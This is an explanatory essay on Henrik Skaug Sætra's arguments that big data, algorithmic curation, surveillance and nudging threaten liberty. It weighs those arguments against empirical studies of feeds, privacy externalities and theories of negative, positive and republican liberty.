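# Henrik Skaug Sætra on AI, Big Data and Threats to Liberty and Democracy

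## Curated information and the tyranny of perceived opinion (2019)

Henrik Skaug Sætra, born in 1980, is a Norwegian political theorist who writes about the effects of digital technology on freedom and democracy. He worked at Østfold University College and is now an associate professor at the University of Oslo. Since 2019 he has argued that systems that collect personal data, steer choices and select what people see can make people less free even when nobody forces them to do anything.

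In *The tyranny of perceived opinion* (2019), published in the journal *Technology in Society*, Sætra examines what happens to individuality when algorithms curate most of what a person reads. The argument became a chapter of his book *Big Data's Threat to Liberty* (2021), which also has chapters on surveillance and nudging.

Big data is the large-scale collection and analysis of data about people's behaviour, used to predict and influence it. Sætra and Mills (2022), in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, treat it as a combination of three activities: gathering massive amounts of personal data, analysing the data, and building the results into artificial intelligence systems. For example, the program that orders a social media feed uses records of what a user has watched, liked and skipped to place the posts they will probably respond to at the top.

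### Three conceptions of liberty

Whether such a program can reduce anyone's freedom depends on what freedom means, which political philosophers dispute. Sætra (2022) uses three conceptions of freedom in *The ethics of trading privacy for security*. Two come from a 1958 lecture by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people. A wall that someone builds to keep walkers off a path reduces it, but a rock that falls across the path does not. Positive liberty is self-mastery. People have it when they can form their own aims and have the means to pursue them, so inner obstacles count as well as outer ones. Berlin distrusted this idea in politics because a ruler who claims to know what people "really" want can use that claim to justify coercing them in the name of freedom.

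The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed liberty as non-domination, also called republican liberty. On this view, people are unfree whenever somebody can interfere with them at will, whether or not that person ever does. In the standard example, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order.

Ida, a hypothetical nineteen-year-old, gets nearly all her news from one app. The company behind it blocks nothing, and she can open any other source she likes. The company could bury any post or person for any reason, and no court or regulator would stop it, but it has never done so. Ida has picked up her plans and opinions from whatever the app happened to show her and has never asked herself whether she wants them.

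Ida is free by the negative standard, since nobody is interfering with her. She is unfree by Pettit's standard because the company holds unchecked power over what reaches her, and unfree by the positive standard because her aims are hardly her own. A good law could end the domination by removing the company's arbitrary power, but it would leave her self-mastery unchanged.

Sætra follows Berlin in treating the conceptions of liberty as different and legitimate values, and he does not choose one over the others. The 2019 article is closest to the positive conception because it stresses individuality and autonomy.

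### From selective exposure to perceived opinion

People have access to more information than ever before, but Sætra argues that this does not necessarily help them know how others think, because selection matters more than access. He describes two kinds of selection that now work together. The first is selective exposure, the old human habit of seeking information that fits one's beliefs and avoiding information that does not. The second is newer: curation by algorithms, which draws on the record of what people have already sought and avoided.

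Together, he argues, they produce filter bubbles and echo chambers. A filter bubble is the narrowed view of the world that results when algorithms personalise what a person sees. An echo chamber is a closed space where people of similar opinion mostly hear one another. The distinction matters because only an echo chamber requires other people. *Filter bubble*, a critical review by Bruns (2019), discusses how the two terms came to be confused.

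Sætra's argument about badly informed people becomes an argument about liberty when he turns to expectations, since being badly informed does not by itself make a person unfree. In his account, the trouble begins when the information and suggestions people receive, and the way they are portrayed, create expectations and so become "leading". People then respond to a picture of what others think and of who they themselves are supposed to be. This is perceived opinion, which is what people take to be the general view, or the view expected of them, based on what they are shown.

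Ida's feed can carry the whole sequence. Suppose an energy company wants to build a wind farm on the ridge above her town.

1. *Selective exposure.* Ida mildly dislikes the plan. She watches a video of a ruined hillside to the end and scrolls past the council's summary of the costs and income.
2. *Curation.* The ranking program records both facts. The next day it places two similar videos near the top and leaves the council out.
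3. *Filter bubble.* After a month nearly every post she sees on the subject is against the wind farm. Nobody has removed the others. They are merely far down.
4. *Echo chamber.* The app suggests a group of local opponents, and she joins. The few members who defend the plan get a rough reception and leave.
5. *Expectations.* The app now recommends pages that "people like you" follow, and her friends see her listed in the group. She concludes that the whole town is against the wind farm, and that she is the sort of person who is against wind farms.
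6. *Loss of individuality and autonomy.* Ida reads that the rent from the ridge would keep the local school open. She types a comment saying that this might be worth it, imagines the replies, and deletes it. Some weeks later she no longer has the thought.

Nobody has threatened Ida, and she would say that her opinion is her own. But she has conformed to a majority that may not exist, since the town might be evenly split. By deleting her comment, she has also made that majority look a little more solid to everyone else in the group. In 1974, the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described this effect as a spiral of silence, in which people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet and so make the minority look even smaller. Research on online self-censorship, including *Silence and Noise* (2026), still uses the idea.

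### Tocqueville and Mill

The article's title adapts "tyranny of the majority", a phrase from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in 1831 and began publishing *Democracy in America* in 1835. Tocqueville feared that a majority could suppress dissent through social pressure as well as through laws. He thought a democratic majority had moral authority in addition to a king's power to punish the body. In his account, dissenters keep their legal rights but lose friends, readers and votes, so they stop speaking and eventually stop dissenting. Sætra concludes that people today would do well to fear "the tyranny of the algorithms and perceived opinion" instead.

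Tocqueville's majority was real and could be counted in an election, but perceived opinion doesn't need a majority behind it. Different feeds can give many groups the impression that they each speak for the country. This makes the pressure easier to produce, since it takes only a skewed sample, but it should also make it easier to relieve. An honest poll of Ida's town would have removed much of the pressure on her, though a poll wouldn't help a dissenter facing a real majority.

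The account of what people lose comes from John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that judgement and moral feeling grow only with use, as muscles do, and that a person who lets custom choose gets no practice in choosing. Society loses too. Mill wanted "experiments in living" because nobody can know which ways of life are good until some people have tried the unusual ones. Science Norway's *Big Brother is watching you* reports that Sætra applied the same idea to surveillance. He said that with less privacy, citizens become slightly less diverse over time, and the experiments that would eventually have benefited society become rarer.

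Mill also supplies an objection. As Sætra himself notes, Mill counted the liberty to associate with like-minded people among the most important, and an echo chamber can be seen as an exercise of that liberty. For a teenager with unusual tastes in a village of three hundred, the village is the echo chamber and the internet is a way out. Curation can help too, since nobody can read everything. Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Algorithms*, grant that algorithms which disseminate information can aid people's decisions. Like-mindedness therefore cannot be the fault in Ida's group. If it has one, it is that she did not quite choose the group, does not know how the app selected it for her, and mistakes its opinions for the whole town's.

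### More alike inside, further apart outside

Sætra holds that online groups can become more conformist internally and more polarised from one another at the same time. A small calculation shows that these two trends are compatible.

Suppose six people rate the wind farm from 0 (never) to 10 (build it now). Three in Ida's group say 2, 4 and 6, and three in a rival group say 4, 6 and 8, so the group averages are 4 and 6. If everyone moves to their own group's average, the ratings become 4, 4, 4 and 6, 6, 6. The members of each group now agree, but the gap between the groups is still 2. For the gap to grow, something else has to happen. For example, the angriest posts might get the most attention, so that members think their own side is more extreme than it is and shift their views to match. The ratings might then end at 3, 3, 3 and 7, 7, 7, with a gap of 4.

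Total variance is the variance within groups plus the variance between them. In the example, it starts at 2.67 + 1, falls to 0 + 1 with conformity alone, and rises to 0 + 4 when each side also exaggerates. Conformity and polarisation are separate quantities, so researchers can find no change in one while the other changes a great deal. Almost all of the research on feeds has measured polarisation.

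### The evidence on feeds

The empirical premise was in doubt before Sætra wrote. In *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on personalisation, whether chosen by users or by algorithms, and concluded that little empirical evidence warranted any worry. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) still found little evidence. On its reading of the studies, Google News mostly reproduced the established industry's news agenda, and social media users came across more news than they otherwise would, especially if they had little interest in it. The centre accepted that particular uses of a single platform can narrow what a person sees.

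Part of the explanation lies in selective exposure itself. Sætra's definition includes both seeking out information that supports one's views and avoiding information that challenges them. People do seek out supporting information, but they seldom go out of their way to avoid challenges.

Findings also depend heavily on method. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) compares how studies define and measure echo chambers. Researchers who map connections between users on one platform tend to find them, while those who look at everything a person reads, watches and hears tend not to. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* (2026) offers a survey index based partly on how diverse users think their sources are, but such perceptions cannot show what the algorithm caused.

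That requires experiments in which researchers change the feeds of randomly chosen users. The best-known early ones ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In one, researchers cut the content users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months and found no measurable effect on polarisation. Two newer experiments, both on X, make the evidence less clear-cut.

Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues published the larger study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, in *Nature* in 2026. In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement and moved opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such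 as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, favorably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither change significantly affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

The asymmetry arose because people had begun to follow conservative activists under the algorithm and kept following them after it was gone. An outsider looking at their accounts afterwards would have seen selective exposure, a set of free choices about whom to follow, even though some of those choices resulted from earlier curation. Sætra describes an influence of human habit on the algorithm, but in this case the algorithm also influenced people's habits.

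The other experiment did find an effect on hostility. Tiziano Piccardi, Martin Saveski and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) reordered the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, without the platform's help. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, and the researchers' software moved those posts up or down. Seeing more or fewer of them shifted people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, which is a small effect, though ten days is a short time. The researchers varied the posts' hostility, not how far they agreed with the reader, so the result doesn't support the idea that hearing too much from one's own side drives people apart.

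Sætra has conceded much of this. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, a July 2024 essay for the political science blog The Loop, he called filter bubbles and echo chambers well-known concerns and added that the evidence does not support fears of effects such as increased polarisation. He sounded more concerned in *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, a September 2025 interview on the podcast Pondering AI. There he said that people are less exposed to divergent opinions and that worldviews in different echo chambers are "much further apart than they used to be". "Our worlds have become quite narrow and that's dangerous," he said.

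Sætra's statements in the 2024 essay and the interview do not fit together well. Reading the essay as about effects and the interview as about exposure does not reconcile them, because the interview's claim that worldviews have moved apart is about polarisation. He named no study when he made that claim, and his claim about exposure is little better supported, given what the reviews found. The 2024 essay is more reliable on this point.

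### If polarisation effects are small

The part of the 2019 argument that has to be dropped is the claim that isolated groups drift apart because their members hear only one another. The experiments give little reason to blame like-minded feeds for much of the division between the American parties.

The argument about conformity does not depend on that picture. In the wind-farm example, the gap between the groups could stay at 2 while every difference of opinion inside them disappeared, and an experimenter who measured only the gap would miss the change. There is also good evidence that displayed opinion influences private judgement. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported in *Science* in 2013 on an experiment with more than 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site. They gave randomly chosen comments a single fake approving vote at the start. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely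 to approve of such a comment, and its final rating was on average 25 per cent higher. Fake disapproving votes did not have this lasting effect, because other readers corrected them.

Sætra's argument goes a long way, from website ratings to the loss of individuality, and its last step is still a conjecture, though a plausible one with Mill's authority behind it. Nobody has shown that people with curated feeds hold a narrower range of views, or live less varied lives, than they otherwise would. A test would not be hard to design. Researchers could assign users to different feeds, ask them what they think most people in their town believe, compare the answers with a poll, and see who is still willing to disagree in public.

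The concern about domination holds up best because it never depended on polarisation. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues in Pettit's terms that social media algorithms can influence people's thought and behaviour without their noticing, that those people have little power over the algorithms, and that company executives gain a means of influencing elections. The *Nature* experiment strengthens this case, because a company that can shift its users' opinions by a few points by reordering the posts they see has a worrying power, even if it doesn't make them angrier with one another.

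But this also shows a problem with the phrase "tyranny of the algorithms". On the negative conception, only interference by human beings reduces liberty, and Sætra and Mills later insist that the interference must be morally attributable to somebody, though negligence is enough. The majority Ida imagines is nobody's act, and her neighbours only posted their opinions. If her negative liberty has shrunk, the people responsible are those who designed the ranking and could have foreseen its effect, and a critic has to show that they could have foreseen it.

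## Privacy as an aggregate public good (2020 to 2022)

The programs that rank feeds use personal data, and most users have clicked a button agreeing to provide it. In *Privacy as an aggregate public good*, Sætra (2020) argues that liberalism does not entitle people to trade away as much privacy as they like for convenience or money, even when they understand what they are giving up and have a real choice. He observes that both defenders and opponents of liberalism think it does, and he bases his argument on premises that liberals already accept.

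Many critics of online consent object to the conditions under which people give it. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, cite several studies in which users neither understood consent notices nor felt in control of their decisions. Sætra's argument goes further, because it would hold even if everyone read every notice in full.

### How one person's data exposes others

Suppose Ida deletes her news app after the quarrel over the wind farm. The company still has her number and knows whom she knows, because four of her friends have let the app copy their contact lists. It can also guess her opinions from its records of thousands of young people from towns like hers. An insurer then offers local drivers a discount for installing a tracker, and once the careful drivers have accepted, Ida's refusal makes her look careless. Puri (2023), in *The Group Right to Mutual Privacy*,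 takes up a classification by Solon Barocas and Karen Levy that covers these three cases, in which people expose one another through their ties, their similarities and their differences.

Similarity matters most for big data, because machine learning consists largely of finding patterns across people. Kasy's *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?* gives the example of employers who want to avoid hiring anyone who will soon have children or ageing relatives to care for. Using data from people who disclose whether they will have such duties (Y), a program estimates the coefficients β that link publicly available facts about them (X) to Y. It can then predict Ŷ = X · β for anyone. An employer can therefore use what other applicants disclosed to reject one who has said nothing about children.

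Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that one person's choice has for others who had no part in it. Since privacy depends on what many people do with their data, Sætra classes it as a public good. Everyone can enjoy a public good whether or not they helped to provide it, so people tend to provide too little of it. He concludes that the market undersupplies privacy and that the state can and should correct this.

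An example with invented numbers shows how privacy comes to be undersupplied. Each of 100 people gains 10 by sharing data, but each disclosure makes all 100, including the person sharing, lose 0.3. Sharing leaves a person 9.7 better off than not sharing, whatever the others do. So all 100 share, and each ends up with 10 − (100 × 0.3) = −20. If nobody had shared, everyone would have stayed at 0.

Each disclosure does 30 of damage in total, and the person who makes it bears a hundredth of that. Better information would not help these people, since each already knows all the figures. Refusing to share does not help either, because a person who refuses while the other 99 share still ends at −29.7 without having consented to anything.

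The result depends on the figures. If sharing were worth 40 to each person, they would all end up 10 ahead, and a ban would make them worse off. Externalities can also be positive, as *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes. For instance, patients' records can reveal a drug's side effects to people who never shared anything. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm that can pass a customer's record to a later seller, which changes the prices that similar customers pay. In some cases where the correlation is negative, the firm keeps the record private even though disclosure would be better overall. Because of externalities, separate choices will not reliably produce the right amount of privacy. Whether they produce too little may depend on the kind of data.

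### What "aggregate" adds

Public goods differ in how individual contributions combine, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983. A single country with the right rocket could deflect an asteroid for the whole world. A dyke around an island is only as good as its lowest stretch, so one household that neglects its part can leave everybody flooded. Sætra places privacy between these extremes. In a sentence that Puri quotes, he calls it an aggregate good because "no single actor can solve it alone", though it does not need everybody to take part.

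Ida cannot secure her privacy by being careful, so policy has to do more than advise individuals. But the state does not have to force everyone into secrecy, because the overall level of privacy is what matters. Some people can publish their lives without ruining everyone else's privacy. Sætra therefore writes of "optimal levels of privacy", which need not be the highest possible.

Sætra's label suits some leaks better than others. In 2018 Californian police needed only a few distant relatives' DNA profiles, found on a genealogy website, to identify the Golden State Killer, a murderer who had eluded them for decades. Prediction from similarity works in much the same way, because a company can estimate β from a sample of the population. Once it has that sample, restraint by everyone else achieves little. Privacy against inference is therefore closer to the dyke than the label suggests.

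That strengthens his case for public action, but it also changes what the action should be. Persuading half the population to share less would do little good, while limiting what companies may infer and how they may use those inferences would do more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economic research on data markets. As a platform collects more data from some consumers, it can predict the others better, so the others' data fetches a lower price and everyone ends up sharing too much. Its remedies include bans on particular inferential uses and differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise so that published results reveal almost nothing about any one person's record. Kasy has a good objection to differential privacy. Because it makes disclosure safe for each individual, it encourages everyone to disclose, and the program can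 still estimate β. He compares it to subsidising carbon emissions to compensate people for climate change.

### Harm, paternalism and individual choice

Sætra justifies intervention by the need to prevent harm to others. This is Mill's principle, and it excludes paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. Pollution rules are the standard example of intervention to prevent harm to others. A factory and its customers have no reason to consider the neighbours' losses when they agree on a price, so the law makes them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* points out that such rules generally have to be mandatory and often limit freedom, but are not paternalist, because they do not protect people against themselves.

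One of Sætra's statements fits awkwardly with this. Kyi and colleagues quote him as writing that "privacy has value beyond what most individuals can foresee", and that government has a duty to stop new technologies from disrupting the provision of privacy. Protecting that unforeseen value prevents harm if the value goes to other people, but it is paternalism if the value goes to the individuals who failed to foresee it, because the state is then correcting their judgement for their own benefit. Sætra doesn't need the paternalist reading in the illustration, where 99 per cent of the damage falls on others, but he would need it for data that expose only the person who shares them.

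Some defenders of privacy would still leave the decision to individuals. In his 2022 article, Sætra cites Helen Nissenbaum for the view that privacy must result from individual choice, and Anita Allen for the view that a society may need coercion to keep enough of it. Nissenbaum's position is convincing against a law that forbids Ida to publish her diary, but much less so against one that forbids employers to predict pregnancies, since Ida remains free to tell anyone she likes. Such laws do disadvantage people who would gladly have sold their data. But an unregulated market does not respect everyone's choice either, since the holdout loses 29.7. Consent may still be useful as one rule among others. In the model in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, it does better than both data minimisation (collecting as little as possible) and no regulation.

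A more serious worry is that a loss of 0.3 is very small to count as a harm. People impose losses of that size on one another all the time, by taking the last seat on a train or bidding up the rent, and a state that could act against all of them would have no limits on its power. Mill's followers have never agreed on how bad a harm must be before the state may intervene. *Individual freedom versus collective responsibility* mentions second-hand smoke as a case they dispute. The philosopher John Harris, writing about reproductive technology, required that harms be "real and present, not future and speculative", so that "imaginative tyrants" could not restrict liberty by inventing dangers. *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* replies that a harm some way in the future can still justify intervention.

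Adding up the losses answers the objection that each one is small, because a total loss of 30 for a gain of 10 is a bad trade however many people share the loss. It does not answer the objection that the losses are speculative. A regulator can show harm by pointing to higher insurance premiums or rejected job applications, but not by saying only that data leaks. Sætra's argument therefore supports rules against particular uses of data better than it supports a general duty to keep data scarce.

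### Groups, governments and assemblies

A real externality does not always require state intervention. Five years before Sætra, Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, started from the same problem: a careless person exposes others, and standard economic theory predicts too little privacy even if everyone values it equally. But people in experiments cooperate more than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, members of a small group can keep their money or pay into a pot, which the experimenter multiplies and then divides equally among all of them. Purely selfish players would pay nothing, but real players pay a good deal, and communication, framing and sanctions can help them keep it up. Fairfield and Engel conclude that communities with such institutions can manage public goods "without heavy-handed government intervention".

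They are persuasive about groups whose members know one another. A family can agree not to upload anyone's DNA, and parents can agree not to post pictures of a school class. But Puri points out that people seldom know they belong to a group created by an algorithm, and that its membership keeps changing. Ida cannot negotiate with thousands of strangers whom a program has found to be like her, let alone punish them. Sætra's argument is stronger for leaks of this kind.

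Kyi and colleagues propose an institution that relies on both government and citizens. A regulator or a company would ask for consent to some use of data, and a randomly selected assembly would hear from companies and independent experts before deciding. It could accept the request, reject it or accept it with conditions, and only recommendations with at least 75 per cent agreement would go forward. In one imagined case, the assembly lets websites use records of clicks to improve their design, but not to run experiments with advertising. In another, it refuses to let a start-up train an image generator on old uploads, because the uploaders could not have known such a technology would exist.

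Kyi and colleagues concede that individuals would lose some autonomy, and they would let people opt out, which is hard to reconcile with the reason for having an assembly. A person who opts out of a "yes" decision remains predictable from everyone else's data. If the 100 people in the illustration voted "no" but 40 of them could share anyway, each of the 60 who kept to the decision would lose 12. Kasy also favours randomly chosen councils but would make their decisions binding, which removes this problem by overriding dissenters.

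### Trading privacy for security

Preventing harm to others can also be a reason to reduce privacy. If a state may restrict data sharing on these grounds, it may also be able to require people to use a tracing app, since carrying a virus onto a bus endangers others far more directly than sharing a contact list. Sætra examines this kind of trade-off in *The ethics of trading privacy for security*. He defines privacy as a voluntary and temporary withdrawal from others, which covers both being unobserved and controlling information about oneself. What people lose when they give it up depends on which conception of liberty one applies.

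Sætra argues that surveillance can change what people do and that, when it is compulsory, it also removes the option of acting unobserved. He therefore finds the narrowest reading of negative liberty too simple. On that reading, people under surveillance lose nothing, because they can do everything that unwatched people can. He admits that treating the lost option as a loss of liberty involves a value judgement. The philosopher Ian Carter measures overall freedom as the number of available actions divided by all actions, available and unavailable. Suppose Ida can do 40 of 50 things. A compulsory camera replaces "walk to the shop unobserved" with "walk to the shop on camera", so she can still do 40 of 50. Anyone who calls her less free must hold that the option she lost was worth more than the one she gained.

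Privacy has a larger role in positive liberty, as a condition for becoming a person who can direct her own life. People need some space out of others' sight to form their aims, so it matters how deeply they are observed. A log of Ida's movements leaves most of that space intact, but a detailed psychological profile does not.

Liberty as non-domination requires the strictest protection of privacy. Privacy makes people harder to control, physically or psychologically, because those in power know less about them, and it lets opponents of a government organise more easily. Data that nobody has collected cannot be stolen, sold along with a company or inherited by a worse government. Sætra adds that people may find new ways to abuse the data given away today. On the republican view, exposure to arbitrary power is already a loss of freedom, though Harris would dismiss the danger of future abuse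 as speculative.

Sætra tests these ideas on two cases, both designed to favour the technology. The first is a compulsory contact-tracing app that works. Phones register anyone who comes within, say, one metre for 30 seconds, store the contact locally for 14 days and alert the user if that person tests positive. The authorities receive only anonymous movement data. Users keep control of their personal information but can no longer escape observation. However, the app may spare them a lockdown, which would restrict their liberty far more.

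Norway's first contact-tracing app, Smittestopp, stored location data centrally, and the health authorities suspended it in June 2020 after the data protection authority objected. Decentralised designs kept the data on people's phones, but according to *From Measurement Failure to Privacy Infrastructure*, this made it difficult to obtain information that epidemiologists needed.

The counter-terrorism case resembles Total Information Awareness, a US Defense Department programme that became public in 2002. It was meant to find terrorists by searching for patterns in financial, educational, medical and other records. The programme lost its funding after protests, though other agencies continued parts of it. Sætra assumes that such surveillance would prevent some attacks, but it would also reach into every area of everyone's life, so it threatens positive liberty and non-domination far more than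 the app does. He does not rule it out, but argues that the threshold for accepting it should be much higher in countries that are already safe, or where people have little privacy left.

Sætra argues that pursuing security without limit eventually makes people less secure. As Hobbes argued, people need some security before they can make much use of their liberty, so early gains in security improve both. Past a certain point, surveillance discourages lawful opposition. People with grievances then have fewer peaceful ways to pursue them, and some may turn to unrest or terrorism. Sætra cites the political scientist Tiberiu Dragu, who used a 2011 model to show that weaker privacy protections can leave a country less safe. This mechanism hardly applies to disease, because the threat does not come from people with grievances.

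Sætra goes further and concludes that there can be no security once privacy and liberty are gone. The mechanism does not support so strong a conclusion. Police states have maintained public order for decades, and their citizens are insecure only if danger from the police counts as insecurity. It should count, since Sætra defines security partly as not being subject to the violence of others. But then his conclusion follows largely from the definition, and a government can't use it to determine how much surveillance it can add before its citizens become less safe.

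## Surveillance and nudging in "Big Data's Threat to Liberty" (2021 to 2022)

Contact tracing and counter-terrorism at least serve a public purpose, but much of the data people produce each day, from cars, phones, household devices and websites, goes to companies. Sætra brought his arguments together in *Big Data's Threat to Liberty*, which covers both kinds of surveillance. Elsevier dates the book to 4 August 2021, but a German library database dates it to January 2022, which is probably why some people cite it as a 2022 book.

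The book has one chapter on each of three threats, surveillance, nudging and perceived opinion, and another, "The three threats in concert", that considers them together. Sætra thinks people misjudge these threats because they use "liberty" without defining it or define it badly. Each of the three chapters corresponds to one of his 2019 articles, and he returned to surveillance and nudging in two 2022 articles. The detailed steps of the arguments described here come from the articles.

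### Three ways of watching

Sætra distinguishes passive observation, active observation and surveillance proper by what the watcher can do with the results. A camera over a town square, for example, would be passive observation if it showed a live picture that nobody could store or act on. It would be active observation if it kept a recording that the police could consult after a theft. It would be surveillance proper if a program searched the pictures for people who seemed about to steal, so that somebody could stop them. Commercial big data mostly counts as surveillance proper because its purpose is prediction.

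In *Freedom under the gaze of Big Brother* (2019), Sætra gave three reasons why surveillance threatens freedom. The first is that others can abuse the information. The other two apply regardless of what the watcher can do with the data. People have a right not to be observed, even by a completely benign watcher, and observation is itself an intervention that can affect the person observed.

He explained the third to Science Norway with the example of a hotel that films its guests' rooms for their safety. A couple would behave differently there, he said, even if they were sure nobody would ever use the footage. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove holds that surveillance causes conformity and self-censorship only when human judgement is involved. Sætra disagrees, arguing that the inhibition occurs in the person observed, whoever or whatever is watching.

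As evidence, he cited a 2006 experiment by Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts. In a university coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box, the researchers alternated weekly between pictures of flowers and pictures of eyes. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes.

Later results are mixed. Stefanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses in 2017 and found that images of eyes increased neither the average amount people gave nor the share who gave anything. But in 2019 Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox pooled 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, and found that eyes reduced it by about a third. In his 2022 article, Sætra uses the research only for a claim about antisocial behaviour, for which the evidence is stronger.

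Even that finding is weak evidence for his conclusion, because a poster is not really watching anybody and a fall in littering is not the conformity he fears. He needs evidence that people give up lawful activities when they think someone is watching. Jonathon Penney provided some in 2016, reporting that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American surveillance. Penney's study was not an experiment, so something else may have contributed to the fall, but it did measure a lawful activity.

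### The cost of opting out

Ida could avoid much commercial surveillance by giving up her phone. But Sætra argued in 2019 that people have so few ways to live without producing data that their participation is close to forced. In one of his examples, a children's sports team shares its information on Facebook, so every parent has to log in. In January 2022 he repeated that opting out can require too great a sacrifice to be a real choice.

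Two months later, he and Mills took a different view of a similar disadvantage. They wrote that the social disadvantage of staying off popular networks is hard to attribute to anyone and resembles a natural necessity, though regulation could change it. On the negative conception of liberty, such a disadvantage does not make people less free.

The two statements are compatible only if particular people are responsible for some of these disadvantages. A parent can name the coach who decided to use Facebook, but no particular person is responsible when a teenager misses parties because her friends all happen to use one app. Her case fits positive liberty better, because that conception also covers whether people have the means to use their options. In the 2019 article, Sætra thought the positive conception gave the strongest argument against current uses of big data.

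### Lost options and hidden cameras

The compulsory camera did not reduce the number of options Ida had, so Sætra could call her less free only by making a value judgement.

Carter and other defenders of negative liberty count combinations of actions, which gives an answer without that judgement. Suppose Ida's employer supports the wind farm and would dismiss anyone who went to a protest meeting. If no one is watching, Ida can attend or stay away, and keep her job or leave it, which makes four combinations. With a camera at the door, she can no longer both attend and keep her job, so three combinations remain.

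If Ida doesn't know about the camera, she doesn't censor herself and feels as free as before. Sætra calls it a paradox that surveillance should seem less harmful to liberty when it is secret, and he thinks only the conception of liberty as non-domination resolves it.

That concedes too much. If the employer hides the camera, Ida still can't both attend and keep her job, even though she doesn't know it. In *The Liberal Value of Privacy*, De Bruin (2010) makes a related argument from negative freedom alone, that invasions of privacy can reduce both people's freedom and their knowledge of how much freedom they have. He includes invasions that make interference possible, as when a thief has stolen someone's identity details but not yet used them.

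The concept of non-domination is needed to explain how a watcher with no plan to act can still reduce someone's freedom. An employer who secretly films the meeting out of curiosity, and would never dismiss anyone over it, still gains the power to do so. On Pettit's view, that power makes Ida less free. Secrecy makes matters worse, because she cannot contest a power she does not know about.

This answer covers active observation and surveillance proper, but not passive observation. For example, a hidden camera whose pictures nobody can use gives its owner no power and changes nobody's behaviour. Only a right not to be observed would rule out such a camera, but Sætra's 2022 article begins by treating privacy as valuable for its consequences, not as a right.

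### Nudges and hypernudges

The purpose of surveillance proper is to let somebody act on what it reveals, and nudging is one way to do so. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised nudging in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are presented so that people predictably choose differently, without removing an option or greatly changing its cost. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake will sell more fruit, and anyone who wants cake can still reach it. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that nudges preserve freedom of choice.

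In *'Hypernudge'*, Yeung (2016) argues that personal data make nudges far more powerful. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which follows the car and calculates another route from its new position if the driver ignores a suggestion. Yeung calls a continuously updated, personalised nudge like this a hypernudge. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a company like Facebook can nudge millions of people at once.

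Google Maps is an odd example of a threat, though, because the driver chooses the destination and the app gives the time saved as the reason for its route. A feed that times its notifications to keep Ida scrolling is more troubling, because the company chooses the aim and gives her no reason.

Yeung doubts that liberal theory can explain what is wrong with such a feed. She writes that liberals have nothing further to object to if the company discloses its techniques and users agree to them. She imagines a notice telling Facebook's users that its algorithm encourages them to prefer the candidates Facebook prefers. Users who read it and stayed might count as consenting, but hardly anyone would read it. She cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. Yeung traces the problem to liberalism's view that people are autonomous whatever their surroundings,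 and the legal scholar Julie Cohen concludes that a postliberal theory is needed.

### Psychological interference

Sætra and Mills reply that liberals need only a better account of interference. They imagine a strong man who keeps someone in an office by blocking the door. He is plainly interfering, even though a stronger person could push past him. Yet on their reading, Berlin treats people who cannot resist a skilled persuader as free to refuse but lacking the means, like people who cannot afford to buy something. By the same logic, the person in the office is free to leave but lacks the strength. Anyone who denies that this person is free to leave needs a reason to say that people who cannot resist a persuader are free to refuse.

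They therefore define liberty as acting according to one's will, provided that the will formed without interference that someone is morally responsible for. They identify four types of psychological interference, which differ in whether the influencer's intentions are open and in how they affect the target's will.

| Type | Intentions | Effect on the will | Example from Sætra and Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
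| Coercive threat | Open | Defies it | A social network warns a user that it will ban her if she posts a certain image |
| Lies and deceit | Concealed | Defies it | A dating app sells preferential access that it never provides |
| Rational persuasion | Open | Changes it | A program shows a voter which party's aims match her interests |
| Subversion of the will | Concealed | Subverts it | A party shows a voter people she admires, with hints that they voted for it |

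Coercion interferes with people's options, while manipulation interferes with how they decide. Suppose posting a picture is a gain of 5 for Ida and being banned is a loss of 8. If she believes a warning that she will be banned for posting, she expects a net loss of 3, so she doesn't post, though she still wants to. Carter counts a threat as coercive only if the person who makes it would carry it out. Sætra and Mills also count bluffs, because people act on what they believe. Manipulation can leave Ida's options unchanged and alter what she wants or what she believes about those options.

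Sætra and Mills consider many nudges manipulation, even when they benefit the person nudged, because they object to the process. Governments may sometimes have good reasons to use such methods, just as they may sometimes use physical force, but they should not describe these methods as preserving freedom. Rational persuasion is acceptable because people can understand why they changed their minds.

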